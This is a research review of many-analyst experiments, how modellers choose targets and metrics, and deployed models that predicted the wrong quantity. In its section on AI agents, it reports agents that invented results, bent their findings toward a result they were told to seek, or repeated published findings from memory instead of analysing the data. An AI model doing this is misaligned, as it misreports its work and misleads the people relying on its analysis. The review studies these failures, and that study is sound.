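In many-analyst experiments, organisers give independent analysts the same question and data, let them work as they see fit, and measure how much their results differ. This doesn't require a right answer, whereas Ambig-DS counted how often agents missed the target or metric that the researchers knew the client wanted.

The spread has two possible sources. Analysts may read the question differently, or they may read it the same way and then make different decisions, for example about which records to drop. If $\hat\theta$ is an analyst's estimate and $R$ is how that analyst read the question, the variance of the estimates divides into two parts:

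$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \text{Var}\big(E[\hat\theta \mid R]\big) + E\big[\text{Var}(\hat\theta \mid R)\big]$$

The total variation in analysts' results combines the differences between the average results for each interpretation of the question with the disagreement among analysts who share an interpretation. A precise question removes the first part but can leave the second unchanged. An experiment with a vague question measures only the total, so separating the parts requires either making the question precise or grouping the analysts by how they interpreted it.

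### Twenty-nine teams and one question about red cards

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty-nine teams, with 61 analysts in total, worked on records of 146,028 player-referee pairs. The records included the number of matches and red cards for each pair, the player's position, height, age and club, and a rating of the player's skin tone from photographs.

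The organisers converted every result to an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a red card for players with very dark and very light skin. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The teams' estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. At the median, if a very light-skinned player had a 0.40% chance of a red card in a match, a very dark-skinned player would have a chance of about 0.52%. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect and nine found no significant effect. The teams used 21 different combinations of covariates, the other variables a model accounts for.

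The full range overstates the disagreement because the two highest estimates were very imprecise. The confidence interval for the highest ran from 0.11 to 78.66. The other 27 estimates lay between 0.89 and 1.71. Still, a reader who saw only one team's report could have reached either conclusion.

Skill didn't explain the spread. The nine teams with the most statistical expertise had a median of 1.39, compared with 1.30 for the rest, and results varied about as much within each group. Teams whose plans other analysts rated highly had a median of 1.31, compared with 1.28 for those with lower ratings. Team leaders' initial beliefs were also only weakly related to their teams' results. Silberzahn and colleagues, who described the research question itself as "clear", concluded that defensible but subjective choices can change a result even when experts work honestly.

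### Four readings of the question

In 2021 two sociologists in Munich, Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl, argued that the question was unclear. They identified at least four readings of it in the teams' reports.

On the literal reading, the question is whether darker-skinned players get more red cards, whatever the reason, and the analyst should simply compare the rates. On the second reading, the question is about discrimination, so the analyst should compare players who are alike in other respects. In an invented example, defenders get a red card in 0.6% of matches and forwards in 0.3%, regardless of skin tone, and 60% of dark-skinned players are defenders but only 40% of light-skinned players are. The overall rates are 0.48% and 0.42%, so the correct odds ratio on the literal reading is 1.14. On the second reading it is exactly 1, because players in the same position get red cards at the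 same rate.

Teams with the third reading looked for the variables that best explained red cards and checked whether skin tone was one of them. This approach, familiar from predictive modelling, leads analysts to add any variable that improves the fit, such as goals scored, which six teams included. But a player who is sent off misses the rest of that match and at least the next one, so red cards reduce goals, and adjusting for goals can distort the estimated effect of skin tone. The fourth group treated the project as an exploration and tried unusual methods to widen the range of findings.

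Most teams never stated which question they were answering. They reported a statistical method and a result, much as the Ambig-DS agents reported a model without flagging their choice of target. Auspurg and Brüderl therefore couldn't tell from reading which question each of the 29 teams had studied, and could identify only ten with certainty as having studied discrimination.

Instead, they fixed the reading themselves and varied the later choices by computer. They chose discrimination, prepared the data once, used one type of model (logistic regression) and decided which covariates were reasonable, excluding goals. Then they ran every combination of the remaining options:

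- age, height and weight could each be left out, enter as a straight line or enter as a curve
- position could be left out, or have five or twelve categories
- the model could include the player's club, the league's country or neither
- the player's record of victories could be in or out

That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 486 models. All gave an odds ratio above 1, and 68% of the estimates were statistically significant. The table compares the spread of these estimates with that of the human teams. The second row is calculated from the teams' published estimates.

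| Estimates | Number | Median odds ratio | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All teams | 29 | 1.31 | 0.45 |
| All teams except the two highest | 27 | 1.31 | 0.18 |
| Teams that clearly studied discrimination | 10 | 1.33 | 0.10 |
| Auspurg and Brüderl's models | 486 | 1.28 | 0.06 |

Auspurg and Brüderl conclude that an unclear question was the main reason for the disagreement, but the table supports a weaker claim. Two teams account for more than half of the original standard deviation. The fall to 0.06 also reflects everything else that Auspurg and Brüderl fixed, including the type of model and the preparation of the data, which they acknowledge can be a source of variation.

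The 486 models include some with no covariates, which answer the literal question rather than the one about discrimination, and their estimates fall within the same narrow range. On these data, choosing between the first two readings therefore makes little difference to the estimate. If differences in reading did cause the wide spread, most of it must have come from the third and fourth readings, through ill-chosen covariates and unorthodox methods.

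The ten teams in the third row are better evidence because they were real analysts who made their own later choices. Their variance was 0.010, about a third of the 0.031 for the 27 teams. But teams that make their question clear may also be more careful in other ways. Every team in the red-card project got the same wording. A cleaner test would randomly assign half the teams a vague question and half a precise one.

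Auspurg and Brüderl also had to guess what the organisers wanted, and supposed it was a test for racial bias. The 2018 paper does discuss at length why referees might be biased, but it also restates the question as whether skin tone correlates with red-card decisions and warns that the data can't identify causes, which fits the literal reading better.

The agreement among the 486 models also did not show that their answer was right. Auspurg and Brüderl calculated that an unrecorded factor correlated at 0.1 with skin tone and about 0.05 with red cards would be enough to make a typical result statistically insignificant. The data lacked each player's exact minutes on the field, which might be such a factor. They thought it fairly likely that the effect would vanish with better data.

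Brian Nosek, one of the organisers of the original project, shared the reanalysis on Twitter. According to Altmetric, which tracks online mentions of research, he described it as a critique of "interpretations" of the original paper, which is milder than calling it a refutation. Silberzahn and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument in the 2018 paper, where they wrote that setting a specific question may have reduced the spread of results. They also described a follow-up project that was letting more than 40 analysts choose their own measures. For academic status, for instance, an analyst could use citations, job rank or the university's standing. Results varied more in that project, and some significant effects were in opposite directions. This is consistent with an open choice of measure adding disagreement, although the two projects also differed in their data and hypotheses.

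### Analysts who start with a more definite question

Other human experiments suggest that analysts would still disagree a good deal if they all understood the question the same way. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (2025), Huntington-Klein, Portner and their co-authors asked 146 teams to estimate the effect of one policy several times under increasingly tight instructions. In the first round, the middle half of the estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points. In the second, when every team was supposed to use the same research design, the span rose to 4.0 points. A written specification may therefore not be enough to produce agreement, though some teams may not have followed it closely.

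*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), the largest recent project, tested published claims. For 100 studies, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses, with one claim and at least five analysts per study. Only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result within a set tolerance. A published claim is usually more definite than a client's request, so much of this disagreement probably comes from choices analysts made after they were given the claim.

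The spread in results can be hard to trace to particular choices. For *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Auer and colleagues (2022) coordinated 161 researchers in 73 teams to test one hypothesis about immigration. They emphasise unconscious decisions as well as deliberate ones, and analysts can't flag assumptions they don't know they made.

### Many AI agents on one dataset

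Coordinating dozens of human teams takes months, but researchers can run the same AI agent thousands of times. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four language models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used three datasets: the red-card records, a trial of whether AI help slows programmers down, and American election surveys. For the surveys, the question was whether professed ideology and policy views are more closely linked among people who watch more television news.

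Unlike the red-card organisers, Bertran and colleagues told every agent which quantity to estimate. For the red-card data, this was the adjusted difference between dark- and light-skinned players in the probability of a red card. A second AI system then read the full record of each run and rejected runs with invented results, missing measures of uncertainty or estimates of the wrong quantity. It passed 3,303 runs, or 67%.

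The approved runs still produced different estimates, which on the television question ranged from negative to positive. Agents differed in how many covariates they used, which regression method they chose and how they combined survey years. The instructions also left part of the target undefined, because they fixed the form of the answer but let each agent construct variables such as the mismatch between ideology and policy views. A client who names a column "customer value" without defining it leaves a similar gap.

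The researchers also varied the agents' instructions. In some they described the hypothesis as plausible, in some as implausible, and in others they told the agent to look for supporting evidence. Switching from the most sceptical instruction to the one that most strongly encouraged a search for support raised the share of runs that supported the hypothesis by 34 percentage points on the television data and 66 on the programming data. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, so a client's passing remark probably matters much less than an order to find a particular result.

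The AI reviewer caught some of this. It rejected 21% to 23% of runs under the three milder instructions but 53% and 57% under the two that told the agent to seek support. The runs it accepted still differed by instruction. Rejection rates also differed by model, at 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 48% for Qwen3 Coder.

Bertran and colleagues also gave agents the written specification of one human team from the red-card project and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so for that analysis at least, the choices the team hadn't written down made little difference to the result.

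*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) cites an experiment by Gao and Xiao in which AI agents also got differing results when they tested the same hypotheses about market quality on the same New York Stock Exchange data. A hypothesis about a stock market, like a client's request, can leave the measure unspecified. For example, if a share price doubles while the number of shares traded falls by a quarter, trading volume falls by 25% in shares but rises by 50% in dollars. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), agents that saw example papers tended to imitate them, so they could come to agree without having better grounds for their choice.

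There is less evidence on whether agents tell their readers about these choices. Bertran and colleagues extracted the choices from the runs and sorted them with a fixed list for each dataset. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 recovered decisions didn't fit the list, and in one case such a decision changed the conclusion. A disclosure form with preset boxes for covariates and methods could therefore omit a choice that mattered, even if the agent completed it honestly. This finding doesn't show how often agents volunteer the information, which Ambig-DS measured.

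Agents in these experiments can repeat published results from memory, and agents that remember the same paper will agree whether or not the question is clear. In trial runs, some of Bertran and colleagues' agents repeated the published red-card findings instead of analysing the data. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* had no test that could distinguish an agent remembering a paper from one doing an independent analysis.

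### Reproducing published astronomy

A scientific paper's methods section is also a set of instructions that can leave choices open. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to reproduce a 2022 study of old stars near the centre of the Milky Way. Every attempt confirmed the main finding, that stars poor in heavy elements are concentrated towards the centre, but the agents couldn't reproduce the numbers. For example, the stated selection rules gave nearly 30,000 stars, while the original analysis had used about 18,000 to 20,000.

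The central number was the spread of these stars around the centre, which the original paper put at about 2.70 kiloparsecs (one kiloparsec is roughly 3,260 light years). Wang and colleagues identified three choices that the paper left unspecified: which of three samples to use, whether to exclude the sky near the plane of the galaxy, and whether to correct the measured parallaxes (the tiny apparent shifts in stars' positions as the Earth orbits the Sun, which astronomers use to calculate distance). All 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations ran and gave answers from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, with one close to 2.70.

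These were planned combinations, so the range shows how much the choices can matter, not how often agents would disagree if they chose for themselves. The match is also weak evidence, because twelve answers spread evenly over that range would be about 0.12 apart, so one would fall within about 0.06 of 2.70 even if none used the original method.

The original astronomers had given the parallax correction in their paper as +0.02 milliarcseconds. The agents had read the figure but didn't connect it with the later calculation. This small correction matters because distance in kiloparsecs is roughly 1 divided by parallax in milliarcseconds. A star with a measured parallax of 0.105 milliarcseconds appears to be 9.5 kiloparsecs away without the correction and 8.0 with it. The apparent gap in the instructions was therefore partly a failure to use them, and a modeller who asked the client about it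 would have been requesting information the client had already supplied.

Before running the 12 combinations, Wang and colleagues examined 13 astronomy papers from *Nature* and found that 11 left unspecified at least one choice that led to the reported numbers. One paper appeared to give three different counts (330, 1,000 and 200) for the same set of simulations. The researchers didn't measure how much each ambiguity would change the results, and they caution that some of the apparent ambiguities may come from faulty text extraction. Their manuscript still has placeholders for the names of the models and the number of runs, so readers can't yet tell which agents struggled.

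### What carries over to predictive modelling

Most of these analysts were estimating an effect, and the data don't include the true effect to check against. A predictive modeller can hold back some rows and see which model predicts them best. This settles many of the choices that divided the red-card teams, such as which covariates to include, and a client who needs only good predictions may not care if two accurate models use different covariates. The second part of the variance, the disagreement among analysts who interpret the question the same way, should therefore usually matter less in prediction.

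Testing on held-back rows can't settle the first part, because each modeller tests on their own target and the scores aren't comparable. The telephone company would see the disagreement only by comparing the two call lists, one with Adams at the top and the other with Brook.

A wide spread between lists would suggest that the request was ambiguous, but it would not show which list the client wanted. The most common reading is not necessarily the right one. A narrow spread is even less informative when the modellers are copies of the same few language models, because, as Bertran and colleagues warn, such models may share blind spots from their training data. When Zhang and Coston ran their child-welfare test without a hint, every reply from the six earlier models missed the intended target.

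## Fieldwork and interviews on how people choose a target

Many-analyst experiments start with a question somebody has already written. To see how a business goal becomes a prediction target, researchers have to watch modellers at work or interview them. Passi and Barocas did both. One of them worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company from June to November 2017 and conducted more than 50 interviews with data scientists, analysts, managers and executives. Their main case is a car-finance project that replaced its goal with a proxy four times and never produced a working model. They changed all the names.

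### From better leads to a credit score above 500

CarCorp, one of the company's subsidiaries, sold car dealers leads, which were the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit or a short credit history. CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve lead quality so that dealers would keep buying leads.

Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at the person's salary, while others thought it mattered whether the dealer had the right car in stock. Everyone on the business team agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business. They narrowed this to how likely the person was to buy a car or be able to finance one, and the project then considered only financing. A person who could get a loan but had no real intention of buying would count as a good lead.

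Dealers also had different rules for approving loans, so one might finance a person another would turn away. The business team and the data scientists therefore decided to predict which dealer was most likely to finance each lead, using dealers' past decisions as the target. This target suited the goal fairly well, although a model trained on past decisions would also learn any prejudice behind them.

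The teams then found that they could not use this target. CarCorp had processed nearly two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers reported which ones they had approved, because they gained little by doing so. The data scientists said there was too little data and told the business team to invest in collecting more. Meanwhile, both teams looked for a substitute in the data they already had.

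They chose credit scores. Dealers relied on them heavily, and adding them as an input had already improved CarCorp's predictions of who could get a loan. But CarCorp could not legally obtain exact scores without each person's consent. It had only approximate ranges for about 10% of its leads, and the business team hoped that machine learning could predict the range for the rest. A person's credit score is the same whichever dealer sees it, so the new target did not indicate which dealer should get which lead.

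The ranges were also incompatible. One supplier might use 476–525 while another used 451–500 and 501–550. As a data scientist called Alex tried to reconcile them, the business analysts suggested simply sorting people into those above 500 and those below, because market research and word of mouth in the trade indicated that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of a loan. This was convenient, but it treated scores of 510 and 590 as equal and ruled out everyone below 500, even if dealers had financed similar people before. It also didn't fully solve the problem, because many leads were in the 476–525 range and could be above or below 500.

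Alex's models were at best slightly more accurate than a coin flip. He tried adding free tax data for each zip code, which didn't help. Data from the credit bureau Experian might have helped, but he couldn't tell without using it, and the company didn't want to buy it without knowing that it would. Two months later, the company halted the project.

Alex blamed the data for CarCorp's failure to predict credit scores, while Ron, a business analyst, blamed the population. Ron argued that people with good credit are much alike, but that bad credit has thousands of causes, most of which the data don't capture. He thought a model could distinguish a score of 750 from one of 450, but not one poor score from another. He may well have been right, but as Passi and Barocas note, his explanation concerns only the last version of the problem, which was predicting credit scores. It doesn't show whether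 CarCorp could have found better leads in some other way.

Each substitution was defensible, but small mismatches add up. Suppose each of the four proxies agreed with the one before it in 90% of cases, and the mismatches were unrelated. By the earlier formula for random proxy mistakes, the last proxy would agree with the original goal in only about 70% of cases. Passi and Barocas don't describe anyone at CarCorp checking the 500 cut-off against the dealer decisions the company did have.

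The client, CarCorp's business team, knew about the substitutions and proposed the last one itself, so this was not a silent misframing. But nobody seems to have asked the dealers what they wanted, even though the whole project was meant to please them. CarCorp might well have used the model if it had been 95% accurate, but that figure would have measured only how well the model predicted the final substitute target.

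### Five criteria for a target

For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they had chosen targets. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making do with the materials at hand. The interviewees usually started with existing data, rather than collecting data to measure a concept, and adjusted the target until it seemed good enough, judging it by five criteria.

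| Criterion | Meaning | What one participant did about it |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The target captures what the modeller wants to measure | Abandoned a model for coeliac disease, despite good accuracy, because its data came from the wrong patients |
| Predictability | A model can predict the target well | Replaced a heart-disease outcome with a kidney outcome |
| Simplicity | People can explain and maintain the target and the model | Rejected an essay scorer with several targets because it made the code "flakier" |
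| Portability | The same definition works in other places | Used coarse health information so that a model could work in different veterinary clinics |
| Resources | The organisation can afford to build and maintain it | Made do with few test scores so that pupils wouldn't lose lesson time to more tests |

### Five ways to change a target

When a target failed one of these criteria, the data scientists changed it. Guerdan and colleagues identify five strategies.

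"Piggybacking" means reusing a target from an earlier project. One participant, working on university admissions, proposed predicting whether a student's college grade average would exceed 3.0, because other admissions teams had done so. Reusing a target saves time and allows comparisons with earlier work, but a target that suited one university may not suit another.

"Composing" means combining several outcomes. A participant who wanted to measure students' work ethic built a model that predicted high-school grades from standardized test scores, then subtracted the predicted grades from the actual ones. A student with a predicted average of 3.4 and an actual average of 2.9 would score −0.5, a sign of poor work ethic. The participant later taught some of these students and noticed that those with low scores were more willing to copy homework. The scores also matched who stayed in college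 and graduated. The match with graduation is weaker evidence than it seems, because higher grades raise the score by construction, and students with good grades are more likely to graduate anyway. Illness or a part-time job could also produce a low score.

"Swapping" replaces one outcome with another, as CarCorp did when it gave up on dealers' decisions.

"Bridging" means using an outcome that is easy to measure in place of one that is hard to measure, and checking the first against the second where possible. A company with an online maths platform wanted to know whether rewriting its lessons had helped weak readers, but it had reading-test scores from only a small fraction of schools. Its data scientists trained a model to predict those scores from the way students worked through an early lesson. They checked the predictions against the scores they had, then used the model to identify weak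 readers at the other schools. The rewritten lessons helped those students a good deal.

"Refining" means making small changes to a definition. A data scientist in animal health needed a rule for deciding from clinical records whether a pet had a disease such as diabetes, but vets couldn't state one in full. So the data scientist drafted a rule, then went through the misclassified animals with a vet and added a condition, repeating this 20 to 30 times. They stopped when the rule covered the main features of the disease, and accepted that about 10% of the labels could be wrong.

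### How an easier target displaces a closer one

In the heart-disease example, a healthcare researcher switched targets because the first was hard to predict. The researcher wanted to predict complications of diabetes and began with a cardiovascular outcome, then changed to a kidney outcome that was strongly related to the blood markers in the data. But the markers were also closely related to the definition of the kidney outcome, so the model may have been partly predicting its own inputs. The researcher accepted this because the project was only meant to demonstrate a new method, but would have worried more about a model meant for a clinic.

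Guerdan and colleagues attribute such choices to people applying some criteria more strictly than others. Several participants had firm minimums for predictive performance, and one used an AUC of 0.7 to decide whether a project should continue. Validity has no comparable numeric threshold, and participants were willing to relax it if the application seemed low-stakes or if they could compensate elsewhere, for example in the user interface. A modeller who works this way will keep changing the target until the score clears the minimum, and each change can move the target further from the goal without worsening any reported figure. The researchers call this "standard erosion" and found signs of it in several projects.

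A small calculation shows what the usual report leaves out. Let $r$ be the correlation between a model's predictions and its target, and $v$ the correlation between the target and the client's real goal. If the predictions are related to the goal only through the target, their correlation with the goal is

$$r \times v$$

The figures below are invented.

| Target | Predictions and target ($r$) | Target and goal ($v$) | Predictions and goal ($r \times v$) |
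|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the goal | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Easier to predict | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

Validation data show only $r$, so the switch to the easier target looks like a large improvement even though the model has become less useful. If the model could predict the closer target only at 0.30, however, the result would be 0.27, and the easier target would serve the client better. The modeller seldom has an estimate of $v$ with which to tell these cases apart.

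Guerdan and colleagues came close to testing this mechanism directly. They gave participants an imaginary project with several possible targets and asked which were better or worse. They then showed participants how well a model predicted each target and asked again. They don't report how many people changed their minds, which would have been a useful measure of how much predictability influences the choice of target.

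### How modellers check a target

The participants thought about validity, though few used the word. Some reasoned from their knowledge of the setting. One considered using length of stay in an emergency department to measure how sick patients are, but objected that a patient might be there for 12 hours because the department was crowded or short of staff. Another wanted to detect students who clicked through hints without trying. Because a student can try hard and still be wrong, the participant combined accuracy with response time and the use of hints.

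Others looked at individual cases. The director of an essay-scoring team, for example, printed out essays and asked former teachers on the staff to explain why each had received its score. Another participant compared the share of patients whose diagnostic codes indicated a disease with its known prevalence, a quick way to spot a borrowed definition that doesn't fit. A third ran a field study to see whether a model that highlighted relevant medical records saved clinicians time. The field study came closest to testing the client's goal and was presumably the most expensive of these checks.

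In the coeliac project, such a check caught a problem that no score on held-back data from the same records could have exposed. The model was meant to find patients at risk in a general clinic, and it predicted test results accurately. But doctors had ordered those tests for people who already looked ill, so the data contained little about the ordinary patients the model would screen. The data scientist noticed this by asking who had been tested and why, failed to find a way round it, and stopped, whereas the CarCorp project stopped because of a low score. After the coeliac project ended, the data scientist came across a family of biostatistics methods that would have suited the problem.

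### Negotiating with the client

Many of these judgements depend on what the client wants, and clients often don't say. *Orienting, Framing, Bridging, Magic, and Counseling* (Kross and Guo, 2021) reports interviews with ten data scientists, five in industry and five in academia, about working with clients. All ten said they discussed the problem with the client before starting the analysis.

One client insisted on a hospital readmission rate but couldn't say what data it required. The data scientist had to ask what counted as a readmission. For instance, a patient who returns after 40 days for a planned operation might or might not count, and the choice could change the rate considerably. She said that whenever somebody requests a number, "There's always a question under the question", so she asks why they want it.

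Another participant asks how the client will use the results, and whether predicting one month ahead would be a success or the client needs twelve months. She also asks clients to sketch the tables they would like to see in the final paper. This seems a clever way to decide how to frame the problem, because a client who can't name a target or a form of output may still know what the finished tables should look like.

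Clients often have more power than the people they hire, which makes such questions harder to ask. One freelance consultant described trying to reassure clients that the questions did not challenge their competence, while suspecting that what the clients had asked for "probably isn't correct". Some participants feared that a client who disliked their results would replace them. Seven of the ten participants described building a reputation and then drawing on it when they had to manage a client's expectations. A junior modeller may therefore recognise a bad target and build the model anyway.

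The two sides can also disagree about success without realising it. Veale, Van Kleek and Binns interviewed 27 people who worked on machine learning for public bodies in five countries for *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (2018). One had built software that predicted where crime would occur. Police officers were disappointed that its maps looked like the ones their analysts already drew. But the software was meant to save the analysts several days of work, so a similar map was a good result.

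A justice ministry wanted to predict reoffending, but its records contained convictions, and some racial groups might be more likely to be convicted for the same behaviour. The ministry's modeller knew this and left race out of the inputs, although a foreign academic had advised including it because it was so predictive. Leaving it out may have reduced the harm, but the model was still trained to predict convictions, and other inputs could carry some of the same information as race.

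### How people choose metrics

There is much less fieldwork on how people choose metrics than on how they choose targets. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, states that there are no widely accepted guidelines for choosing a metric and that the choice usually falls to data analysts and data scientists. That sounds right, but it is a general remark, not a finding. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022) examined the metrics in 200 conference papers, whose authors usually have no client to satisfy. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) draws on interviews with 19 practitioners about evaluating products built on language models, which is quite a different task. For predictive models built for a client, the evidence is mostly a few anecdotes.

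*Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) gives the most detailed example. It appears to describe the same fieldwork as the car-finance paper under different pseudonyms. Another subsidiary wanted to know which customers were likely to cancel. The data scientists built two models and reported their "accuracy" as about 30% and 20%, but these figures were precision, the share of flagged customers who did cancel. A business analyst who had expected 80% or 90% said the figures shattered his expectations.

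Whether 30% is bad depends on how many customers cancel overall. If 5% do, a list on which 30% cancel has six times as many cancellations as a random list of the same length. A metric such as lift would have made this clear, but the team didn't switch to one. It came to attach less importance to accuracy and replaced yes/no labels with a list of customers in order of risk. The director of data science gave the reason: "By doing this we deemphasize the 30%".

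The ranked list was probably the better product, since the business could start at the top and contact as many customers as it had time for. But the team chose it partly because the original number was embarrassing, and the same change could just as easily hide a useless model. The client's analysts were no safeguard against this, because they called the results useful within minutes without looking at the metrics or individual accounts. They did so because the model's most important factors were ones they already watched. The subsidiary's chief technology officer wanted the model to find as many departing customers as possible, even if that meant more false alarms.

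Veale and colleagues found similar confusion in a police department that was predicting car accidents. Its data had 40 million records and very few crashes, so the model seemed about 100% accurate, which pleased senior managers, but the model's precision was only 20%. The modeller had concluded that managers understood only statements such as "a one in five chance of an accident here tomorrow".

People can agree on a metric in advance and still choose a poor one. A contractor who scored gang members' risk of involvement in knife crime agreed with the police on a target of about 75% accuracy before building the model. This let the contractor stop at eight variables, having started with 18,000, and keep the model understandable. But if "accuracy" meant the share of correct predictions and fewer than a quarter of the gang members were involved in knife crime, a model that flagged nobody would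 have met the target.

People also choose metrics by piggybacking on what others in their field already use. The essay-scoring director interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues adopted quadratic weighted kappa, the most prominent metric in the field. It measures agreement between two sets of scores and penalises each disagreement in proportion to the square of its size. The resulting model almost never awarded the top mark of 6, and some students rewrote an essay up to 60 times trying to get it.

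The squared penalty may explain this. Suppose an essay has a 45% chance of deserving a 6, a 35% chance of a 5 and a 20% chance of a 4. Awarding a 6 gives an average squared error of 0.35 × 1 + 0.20 × 4 = 1.15, while awarding a 5 gives 0.45 × 1 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.65. Ignoring the metric's correction for chance agreement, 5 is the safer mark even though 6 is the most likely. The director eventually chose a metric that balanced accuracy against giving students some chance of a perfect score.

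### What a few interviews can establish

These studies are good evidence that certain practices exist and fairly good evidence of how they work. One well-documented case is enough to show that a company can go from lead quality to a credit-score cut-off by reasonable steps. Fifteen interviews should reveal most of the common habits. If 20% of data scientists do something and would mention it, a random sample of 15 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

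These studies are poor evidence of how often the practices they describe occur. Two of Guerdan and colleagues' 15 participants used bridging. Even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true share between 2% and 40%, and this sample wasn't random because the researchers recruited through their professional networks. Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in other projects but chose the car-finance case because it showed them especially clearly. Kross and Guo interviewed no clients, and they left out data scientists whose main job is building machine-learning systems.

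Interviews are also weak for studying silent misframing, because a modeller who never noticed making a choice can't describe it. Researchers therefore hear only about choices that somebody noticed. A researcher inside the company can see more, but only in the projects under way at the time.

### In defence of improvising

Guerdan and colleagues think it is mostly unrealistic to tell teams to define what they want to measure, collect the right data and only then train a model. CarCorp couldn't make dealers report their decisions, and the data scientist on the coeliac project said that "you can't create data that don't exist". The maths company could have tested more students, but its data scientist thought the tests would take too much time from lessons.

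Improvising can also improve the goal. The essay-scoring team learned that students needed a chance at a perfect score only after seeing a model that never gave one. The vets could recognise a mistaken diagnosis in a record long before they could write a rule that avoided it. Some researchers recommend that modellers register their target and metric before training anything, as many psychologists do with hypotheses, but following this advice strictly would have prevented both corrections.

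Passi and Barocas add that there may be no perfect way to translthe goal into a target. A model that matched leads to dealers would have given most applicants a chance with at least one dealer, but it would have catered to the dealers' existing preferences. The cut-off at 500 would have excluded many people, but it might have introduced dealers to applicants they had overlooked. Which target is fairer depends on what people care about, and the staff never explicitly discussed that question.

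The weakness of this defence is that the people who improvise also decide when the result is good enough, usually while facing a deadline and a disappointing score. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that teams agree on a minimum standard for every criterion, including validity, before they start. Teams could then change the target as often as they liked, but they could not lower the standard to suit it, and they would have a reason to stop if no target met it. Setting a minimum for validity requires some evidence other than the proxy itself. The maths company had reading scores from a few schools, and the animal-health team had a vet who could read the notes. Even CarCorp had some dealers' decisions, too few to train on but perhaps enough to test whether a score above 500 meant what the analysts thought it did.

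## Deployed models that predicted the wrong quantity

CarCorp halted its project before anyone used the model. Other organisations have relied on a model for years before outside researchers or a randomised experiment showed that it predicted something other than what they needed. The table shows four cases.

| Case | Goal | What the model predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Care management | Give extra help to the patients who need it most | Future health-care cost |
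| Sepsis alerts | Warn clinicians before they recognise sepsis themselves | Sepsis as clinicians recorded and treated it |
| Customer retention | Keep customers who would otherwise leave | Which customers are likely to leave |
| School dropout | Help more pupils to graduate | Which pupils are unlikely to graduate |

Cost is a biased proxy for need. The sepsis target was recorded only after clinicians had already acted. The retention and dropout models predicted the right event, but the organisations needed to know how a phone call or extra teaching would change its likelihood.

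### Health cost in place of health need

American health systems offer extra help to patients with complex needs and use commercial software to choose them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. It reaches 70 million patients a year in the United States, according to the team's slides in SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*. Such software is usually meant to find people who will get sick, and this product used patients' future health-care costs as the measure.

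The model predicted patients' health care costs accurately. But when researchers compared its scores with the number of active chronic conditions, a measure of health, they found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Black patients have less access to care, so less money is spent on them at the same level of illness.

Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on one group of patients and $1,500 on another. A patient in the first group with six conditions costs $12,000, and so does a patient in the second group with eight. A perfect cost model gives them the same score. If spending per unit of need is $a$ in the first group and $b$ in the second, then

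$$\frac{\text{need in the second group}}{\text{need in the first group}} = \frac{a}{b}$$

for patients with equal scores, which is 1.33 here. More accurate cost predictions can't shrink that ratio.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who receive extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Retraining the software on another target wouldn't necessarily achieve this. A model trained to predict chronic conditions would rank the patient with eight conditions above the one with six, as it should. But a condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so unequal access to care would distort that target too. The sickest patients also aren't always the ones who would benefit most from extra help.

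This case provides the clearest evidence of the four that the target was at fault. The software predicted costs well, so a weak algorithm can't explain why it ranked sick Black patients too low.

### Sepsis that clinicians had already spotted

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Treatment works better the sooner it starts, so an alert is most useful if it arrives before clinicians notice the sepsis. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

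In the training data, Epic defined sepsis as cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, who evaluated the model, described this target as "sepsis that was recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians" in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

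Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Singh and his colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations, using a definition of sepsis closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

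The same study measured what the model added to ordinary care. Of 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged 183 (7%) who hadn't received antibiotics promptly. For the other 93%, either the model missed the sepsis or clinicians treated it promptly anyway.

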